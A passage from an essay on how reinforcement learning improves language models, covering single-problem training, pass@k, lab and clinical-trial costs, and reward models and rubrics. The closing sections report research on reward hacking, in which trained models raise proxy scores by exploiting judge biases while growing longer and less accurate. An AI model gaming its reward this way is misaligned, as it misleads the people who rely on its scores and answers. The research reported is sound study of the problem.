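The last column divides log₂(N), the information in the number itself, by H(1/N), the information in the first guess. The prediction is roughly right over a wide range. Random guessing would find the number after N attempts on average, and the network took longer every time. The post still suggests that the network did slightly better than random search, because the number of attempts grew a little more slowly than N. Most of the run apparently passed before the network's first success.

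A reward for getting closer to the number did much worse than a right-or-wrong score. With this reward, the network took 7,004 attempts to succeed when N was 10, and never succeeded within 10,000 attempts for larger N. According to the post, this was because the network collected partial credit without finding the answer.

The experiment supports Ord's arithmetic but doesn't test the objection to it, because the network started with no prior knowledge. A similar experiment on a language model failed. The model learned the number in only 3 of 120 runs, probably because the settings were poorly chosen.

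### Training on a single problem

A better test of the objection is how little material a pretrained model needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems gave.

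The problem asks for the equation of a circle through three points and the slope of a line that cuts it. The untrained model already solved it in 22% of attempts. Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked about as well even though its stored answer is slightly wrong. The untrained model gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of attempts, but the verifier accepted only 12.8, which the model gave in 6%. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from a problem that it can nearly solve and whose answer key is wrong.

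Before training, the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space or never stated a final answer in the required form, and much of the improvement came from fixing these problems. The table shows how close other kinds of training came to the same result. Wang and colleagues did not choose the stopping point the same way in every experiment, which can change a score by a point or two.

| Training | Score on MATH500 |
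|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| One problem the model almost never solves | 45.0% |
| A reward for varied output, with no score for answers | 63.4% |
| 1,209 problems, with a reward for any readable answer, right or wrong | 65.0% |
| One problem the model solves in 22% of attempts | 73.6% |
| 1,209 problems, with a reward for right answers | 73.6% |

Rewarding the model for any readable answer, right or wrong, gave about three-quarters of the full improvement on MATH500 and about 60% on average across six mathematics benchmarks. The rest of the improvement depended on whether answers were right. The pass rate also mattered. Training on nearly every problem raised the score by around 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems on which the model almost never earned a reward, one because it was too hard and the other because the answer key was wrong.

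The model trained on only one problem, but it made 1,024 attempts at each step and more than a million in total before its solutions to that problem turned into gibberish. Its score on other problems kept improving long after it had mastered the training problem, even though a pass rate near 100% should have left nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward for varied output kept causing occasional mistakes, so some groups of attempts still contained both successes and failures.

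*One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other subjects. The researchers had AI models invent a problem combining biology, chemistry and physics, about how many photons it takes to split a short piece of DNA. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this problem alone raised its average score across subjects from 6.4% to 30.8%, while training it on 1,389 selected mathematics problems raised the score only to 25.0%. The stored answer again appears to be wrong. It should be three, because two photons supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole needed, according to the figures in the problem.

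Training on one question about DNA raised the model's biology score from 5.1% to 54.2%. One question can't teach that much biology, so the model must have known most of it already. Even putting a solved algebra problem in the prompt, with no training, raised the score to 38.7%.

Single-problem training therefore supports both the objection and the concession. A few well-chosen bits of information can greatly improve a pretrained model's scores, but mainly by getting it to use what it learned in pretraining. Such gains can spread across subjects, which seems to contradict Ord's prediction that learning would be narrow. However, when Cheng and colleagues trained two larger models on 48,000 mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, while on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

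### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever gives a model abilities it didn't have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates roughly what share of problems the model can solve at all.

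Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

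The table of pass rates helps explain this result. A problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts will usually count as solved at pass@256, but a group of eight rollouts, the number Yue and colleagues normally used, contains a success only about 4% of the time. Training therefore rarely rewards the solution, and updates made for other problems can make the model less likely to produce it. Using 32 rollouts per problem improved pass@k slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher.

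The changes from reinforcement learning can also be surprisingly small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever their first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, 90% of the improvement from training. With 256 attempts, the two models combined this way solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Making the untrained model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to give 35% of the improvement. However, a replaced token can change everything that follows it, so a few replacements can have a large effect.

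Other experiments have found that training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues tested a model on BoxNet, a planning task that it rarely solved. After training on mathematics, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. The researchers also compared the model's strategies before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its solutions followed one that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the untrained model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16.

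Chess lets researchers study what a model learns more closely, because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move in the solution. On easy puzzles, this made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

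Pass@k can't settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues proved that it can rise or fall when a model changes only how often it uses its existing strategies, so a higher score at 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the model learned a new one. Whether an ability is "new" also depends partly on how the word is defined. A model gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in a formal sense it could already produce any solution.

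For discovery, it matters more whether practice can help a model find solutions it would otherwise almost never reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, because a model can practise the steps of a problem separately and then combine them. Suppose a task has five independent steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the hard task 59% of the time, even if it never earned a reward on that task. This requires easier tasks that use the same steps, and a verifier for those tasks.

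### Scaling curves

Published scaling curves for reinforcement learning fit this picture. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits performance R to an S-shaped curve, which Cheng and colleagues write as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the level at which progress stops. C_mid is the computation that gives half the total improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. Performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The information argument implies a similar pattern, because the model learns little from each attempt at first, when most attempts fail, and at the end, when most succeed. But other scores that can't exceed 100% often follow S-shaped curves, so the shape alone is weak support for the argument.

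Cheng and colleagues tested how well such curves predict further progress by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Up to step 200, the S-shaped curve was hard to distinguish from a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, so a developer often can't tell early in a run how far it will go. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run that included programming levelled off.

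Progress also takes more computation as rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as DeepSeek-R1's roughly did, 100 times the computation allows only about 10 times as many steps.

These curves mostly describe models that could already solve a fair share of the problems. The chess experiments varied the starting point, and Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning well. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. With small compute budgets, the best results came from using nearly all the computation for pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text also improved faster when it was pretrained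 for longer.

### Starting in a new field

Suppose a laboratory wants a model to propose compounds and can afford 200 assays, each scored as right or wrong. If 5% of the model's proposals work, the laboratory can expect about ten successes, and the scores carry up to 57 bits of information. If 0.1% work, there is an 82% chance that all 200 fail, and the scores carry about 2 bits on average. A model trained on those scores alone would learn almost nothing, though assays can return more detailed results, which helps. The laboratory may also be unable to tell how poor the model is, since it takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1%.

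Developers therefore buy demonstrations before they run trials. Training on worked solutions from experts is a direct way to raise a model's pass rate to the 2 or 3% that developers look for. Sometimes a few solutions are enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked ten mathematics problems that a model could barely solve in 256 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, on average across five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

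The method also selected practice problems of suitable difficulty, so the solutions may not account for the whole gain. It needed fewer demonstrations because it made many attempts, up to 768 on each problem, to find the right ones. That many attempts is feasible in mathematics but not when each attempt is an assay.

Demonstrations exist only for tasks that a person or another model can already do. An unsolved problem has none, so the model's first success has to come from what it learned in pretraining, practice on related problems, or a very large number of attempts.

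## What happens when each trial is slow or expensive?

A training run of 1,000 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, requires 1,024,000 attempts, or rollouts. They would cost about $100,000 at 10 cents each, which a small company could afford, and about $100 million at $100 each. These prices are illustrative, but real prices span a similar range.

### The budget at real prices

For software tasks, computing is most of the cost of each attempt. Mechanize bases its figure of $15 per million tokens on the price of xAI's Grok 4. An attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark, uses about 20,000 tokens, and one at a more demanding practice task uses about 100,000.

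Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists a $39 test for whether a DNA sequence yields any protein in a cell extract. Ginkgo charges $149 to make and purify a minibinder, a small protein designed to attach to another, and measure the amount. Neither test shows whether the protein does anything useful.

| Trial | Price | Wait for the result | Cost of 1,024,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
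| Software task, 20,000 tokens | $0.30 | Seconds to hours | $0.3 million |
| Software task, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | Seconds to hours | $1.5 million |
| Software task, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | Seconds to hours | $7.7 million |
| Protein expression test | $39 | Up to 10 days | $40 million |
| Minibinder production | $149 | 7 to 11 days | $153 million |

A large AI developer could afford a million assays even at list price, and would presumably pay less for an order that size. Waiting is the bigger obstacle, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. A laboratory can run all 1,024 assays for one update at the same time, but the developer needs their results before making the next update. If an assay takes two weeks, 1,000 updates take about 38 years.

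Two weeks is a realistic time to wait for lab results. Twist Bioscience offers antibody measurements in as few as 15 days (*For AI/ML teams in drug discovery*). The fastest screening package in GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent* takes four days. At that speed, 1,000 updates would still take 11 years.

A developer could make fewer and larger updates instead. Two-week assays allow 26 rounds a year, so fitting a million assays into one year would take about 39,000 per round. But every assay in a round tests a proposal from the same version of the model, so the model can't learn from a mistake in one proposal before repeating it in others. A developer could also overlap the attempts, as the K2 team does with slow agent tasks, but the results would then come from older versions of the model. If the model were updated every hour, each two-week assay would test a proposal from a version 336 updates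 old by the time the result arrived.

Slow trials are much less of a problem when the model already has most of the skill, because ten updates may then be enough. With a two-week assay, ten updates take 20 weeks and cost between $400,000 and $1.5 million at Ginkgo's prices.

### Noise and the number of trials

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change has raised a model's success rate from 50% to 55%. By the usual convention, the comparison should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials needed for each version is then

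n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For success rates of 50% and 55%, the formula gives about 1,560 trials per version, or 3,120 in total. That costs about $4,700 at $1.50 a trial and $465,000 at $149. Small improvements take many trials to confirm because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise from 50% to 52.5% takes about 6,300 trials per version, while a rise from 25% to 50% takes only 55.

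In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed minibinders for a set of target proteins, and outside laboratories tested them. When the models worked on many targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's attached to their targets. Confirming a difference that small would take about 1,700 designs per model, but the whole campaign tested only 1,320. Distinguishing Mythos Preview's rate from the field's typical 10 to 15% would take only about 120 designs per group.

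Reinforcement learning doesn't need this much certainty at each update, since errors in individual updates partly cancel out over a run. But a developer choosing between two training methods or two drug candidates can't rely on errors canceling out.

### What developers pay for demonstrations and practice environments

Developers avoid some real trials by paying people to demonstrate a task or build a simulated environment for practicing it. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average. A practice task usually costs $200 to $2,000, which at that rate would pay for between 2 and 24 hours of an expert's time. In *The data black hole*, Patel estimates that the companies supplying expert data and practice environments have billions of dollars in annual revenue.

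Imitation websites cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train an agent that uses a web browser. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Such a copy can support hundreds of tasks, so with 300 tasks it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

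Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over a year. That is still small compared with the cost of computing, since OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, and the hard part was supervising them and checking their work. One complained that many of the website copies on sale were too buggy to use for training.

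Most of these environments imitate software. The physical processes that robots and laboratories depend on are much harder to copy accurately.

### Robotics

Robot developers rely heavily on demonstrations. People wear sensors or hold robot-like grippers while doing ordinary work, or operate a robot by remote control. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of such recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026, Generalist AI had half a million hours, more than five times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Patel estimates that all developers together have collected millions of hours.

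The company has found a scaling law for this data. The more recordings it used in pretraining, the more accurately a model could predict the next movement after further training on a set of tasks, such as handling clothes. The company uses this law to estimate how much data a customer's task would need. However, a model that predicts most movements well can still fail at the task, for example by dropping a shirt. GEN-0 improved on every task the company tracked, but The Robot Report notes that it didn't perform well enough for commercial use.

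Each new generation of Generalist AI's models has needed less data to learn a task. GEN-1 could reach a success rate above 99% on some tasks after further training, and Sacra reports that setting up a new task took about an hour of robot demonstrations. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tested the next model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its prompt, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. With five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten updates to its parameters, it succeeded 83% of the time. The model had already been in pretraining for more than eight months.

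These success rates are too low for long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a robot gets each right 83% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 2% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. GEN-1.5 can sometimes recover from its mistakes, which would improve these figures, but its memory covers only 30 seconds.

Generalist AI says that data no longer limits robotics, while Patel argues that even millions of hours of data are not enough for complex, open-ended work. The GEN-1.5 results are compatible with both views. A pretrained robot model now needs very little data to learn a simple movement, but nobody has shown the same for tidying a kitchen.

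Robots can also learn from their own attempts. If one attempt takes a minute, including the time to reset the scene, a million attempts take about 17,000 hours. A hundred robots could finish them in a week. Each attempt can't be sped up much, but it is short, so a robotics company can make up for slow trials by buying more machines.

### Laboratories run by AI

In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the system uses the results to propose more. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixture of salts, sugars and other reagents. Robots prepared each mixture four times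 in wells of 20 microlitres, usually left it for 20 hours, and then measured how brightly the test protein glowed.

The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, but in only six rounds. Smith and colleagues consider this enough data to support reinforcement learning. It would allow 35 updates of 1,024 attempts each. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published one, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

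GPT-5's contribution to the saving is hard to determine. The new mixture costs about 23% less per litre, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the older mixture, and by the team's figures, using less of them produced about five-sixths of the saving per litre. The standard protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. Halfway through, the team improved the extract and the DNA at the same time as it gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper on the older mixture. Smith and colleagues took the older mixture's yield from that paper and report no comparison with another way of choosing mixtures.

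Noise was a problem in the first round, when results for the same mixture on the same plate could vary by more than 40% of their average, as GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook. The team changed some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the variation, so this change improved precision about as much as running 5.5 times as many repeats would have.

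The small wells also did not fully reproduce conditions in the larger tubes the team used for its final comparison. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. Another of the team's best mixtures, tried on twelve other proteins, produced six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the results cover one protein and one system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocol.

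Some chemistry experiments are much faster. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The system mixes chemicals in tiny flowing droplets, measures the product and uses the result to adjust the next recipe. At six minutes per experiment, 1,000 successive updates would take about four days if each update needs only one experiment.

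Fast feedback can still be misleading. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Google prototype that seemed to have found a better molecule in a screen involving the protein myoglobin. A control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognize its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Controls like this use some of the available trials, but without them the system would have kept refining a molecule that didn't work.

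It is also unclear how much language models learn from small numbers of results. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, simulated a laboratory using 36 existing sets of protein measurements. A language model started with 96 measurements and received 96 more in each of six rounds. It decided which proteins to measure and how to edit a program that predicted their properties. The program's final predictions were no better than with random edits, though the experiment couldn't rule out a small difference. The model's edits did help in some narrower comparisons.

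*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports a more favourable result for CRISPR screens, in which researchers alter many genes to find the ones that affect a trait. Language models chose genes better when they could see the results of earlier rounds. But they gained less than a model trained specifically to use such feedback, which suggests that general models don't yet make full use of each result.

AI has sped up design much more than testing. Claude designed its minibinders in sessions of 24 to 48 hours, work that can take a specialist weeks. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that testing 1,260 of them took just under three weeks. If two days of design precede three weeks of testing, making design instant would only shorten the cycle from 23 days to 21.

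When trials are slow or expensive, ideas accumulate faster than laboratories can test them. In a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about only five of the amino acids.

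### Clinical trials

As Anthropic points out, a protein that attaches to its target is only a first step towards a drug. A drug candidate must then pass trials in people. The industry group Biotechnology Innovation Organization measured how long these trials take and how often they succeed in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Candidates that pass |
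|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe in a small group? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Should doctors be allowed to prescribe it? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Testing a new drug and getting it approved takes 10.5 years on average, and 7.9% of candidates succeed. The final outcome, approved or not, therefore provides about 0.4 bits of information. Each trial also produces much more detailed data, but waiting for the final outcome is a very slow way to find out whether a method of designing drugs works.

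Moore, Heyward and colleagues (2020) estimated that trials behind US drug approvals from 2015 to 2017 had a median cost of about $41,000 per patient (*Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*). At that price, a trial with the 3,120 patients needed to distinguish a recovery rate of 55% from one of 50% would cost about $130 million.

AI-discovered drugs did well in early trials, but few had finished later ones. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials completed by the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Only 10 had finished Phase II, and 4 of them succeeded. With so few trials, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so this result doesn't show that AI-discovered drugs succeed more often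 than the usual 29%.

The difference between the two phases may reflect what AI can optimize. Phase I depends heavily on the molecule's own properties, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and chemists have plenty of data on these. Phase II also tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if the theory of the disease is wrong.

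Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, had encouraging results in a Phase II trial. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. But fewer than 20 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

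### What makes trials cheaper, and what can't be hurried

Small volumes reduce the cost of laboratory trials. At the prices Smith and colleagues used, the ingredients of a 20-microlitre reaction cost less than 3 cents, although plates, machines and staff add to that. Laboratories can also pool many trials into one experiment. BioSpace's *Manifold Bio Demonstrates Million-Scale Experimental Validation of AI-Driven Protein Binder Design* describes one that tested a million designs against 127 targets and found binders for 68% of the targets. The million designs are about as many attempts as the whole training run of 1,000 updates, but all the results arrive in one round, and they show only which designs bind to which targets.

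A model that makes better proposals needs fewer trials. At the typical success rate of 10 to 15%, a laboratory has to test seven to ten designs for each one that binds. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a success rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets for Claude Mythos 5.1, or about two tests per success.

Analyzing results faster also saves time. In one case, Claude processed a chemical sample's raw data within 25 minutes. The contract laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because of the laboratory's scheduling.

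In robotics, handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A simulated demonstration can sometimes replace a recorded one. Generalist AI put a simulated demonstration in the prompt of its GEN-1.5 model and had a real robot carry out the task, though the company had used no simulated data in pretraining.

Developers can also replace some real experiments with simulated ones during training. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives a model a budget for simulated experiments, each with its own price. After 16 updates, the model succeeded on 72% of new tasks that involved checking an earlier finding, up from 58% after eight. Over the same period, its success rate at comparing laboratory methods fell from 17% to 13%, so practice on one kind of experiment didn't carry over to another. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a world model to predict the results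 of AI experiments, so the developer doesn't have to train a new model to score every proposal.

None of these methods makes cells grow faster. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, told Reuters that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time (The Insider, *Anthropic открыла собственную биолабораторию и хочет научить Claude управлять роботами*). Anthropic has opened its own laboratory but doesn't plan to run trials in people. It also says many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. Governments and companies could shorten those delays, for instance by recruiting patients faster.

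Researchers can finish some clinical trials sooner by enrolling more patients. Suppose they need to observe 300 heart attacks to test a heart drug, and 1% of patients have one each year. With 10,000 patients this takes three years, and with 30,000 it takes one. At $41,000 per patient, the extra 20,000 patients would cost about $800 million. But a one-year trial can't detect a side effect that appears in the third year, however many patients it includes. If a drug is supposed to keep people alive for five years, researchers have to follow them for five years or rely on an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour. Only longer trials can establish whether that sign predicts survival.

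## What happens when success is hard to judge?

At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumes, a model can write a thousand one-page business plans for about $15. Finding out which of them are good costs more, and the same is true of essays, research ideas and advice. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so when there is no verifier, developers use a model of people's preferences, a written marking scheme, a model's check of its own work, or a real result that arrives later. Most of these are proxy rewards, and a model that trains on a proxy for long enough tends to raise its score without doing better work.

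### Reward models

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to give one answer a mark. To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which they prefer. The developer then takes a language model, adds an output that produces a single number, and trains it to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

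P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without any further human work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model trains on a reward model's scores. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict its choices. The team then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and tracked its scores from both that model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

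The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The fall depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The team measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is near zero when two models would write much the same text. The true score then follows one of two formulas:

Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

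Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. When a developer picks the best of n answers, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held at 60,000.

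Reward models did better when they were larger or were trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times worked no better than training on them once, although four times as many comparisons helped a lot. Extra computation didn't make up for having less data here, though it partly can in pretraining.

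Part of the problem is noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error. When quality and error vary equally, only half of any improvement in the score is real. But well-behaved noise of this kind would never make true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that noise can't be the only cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a third part to the score, the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. A model can learn to produce whatever a bias favours, and averaging more scores doesn't remove the bias.

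A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this worked no better than stopping training early, though the result may depend on the settings.

### Rubrics

A reward model gives no reason for its score, whereas a rubric breaks the judgment into criteria that a second language model can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, usually working from a reference answer. One question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric includes points for using the right formula, recommending a safe first dose, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first.

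During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks them. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = Σ(weight × met) ÷ Σ(weight), where "met" is 1 or 0

In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. Training is otherwise the same as in RLVR. The table compares ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking schemes written by physicians. The scores are for 1,000 other prompts.

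| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a person | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the value came from expert knowledge in the reference answers. A rubric written by a model without that knowledge did no better than directly comparing answers with the reference.

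The design also has a weakness, because in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and marked the HealthBench answers afterwards. A model could therefore score higher by learning what GPT-4o-mini favours, without giving better medical answers. The team's other test is less exposed to this problem because it uses multiple-choice science questions. On that test, the best rubric method beat plain marks by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

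Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had a panel of three leading models mark its answers separately. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit and counted how many of those credits all three panel members rejected.

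| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15 to 21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19 to 28%, no trend |

An 83% agreement rate with the panel can overstate how usable a judge is for training, because training concentrates on the cases where the judge is wrong. Those cases offer the easiest remaining gains in score. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

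Even the stronger judge didn't solve every problem. After medical training with it, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

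The likely cause is that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, so the model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that leaving out criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to their results. They suspected that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes matter.

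The panel members are also language models and could share biases, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment only once. However, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, using one stronger judge instead of a panel. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The model's score from the training judge rose to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell.

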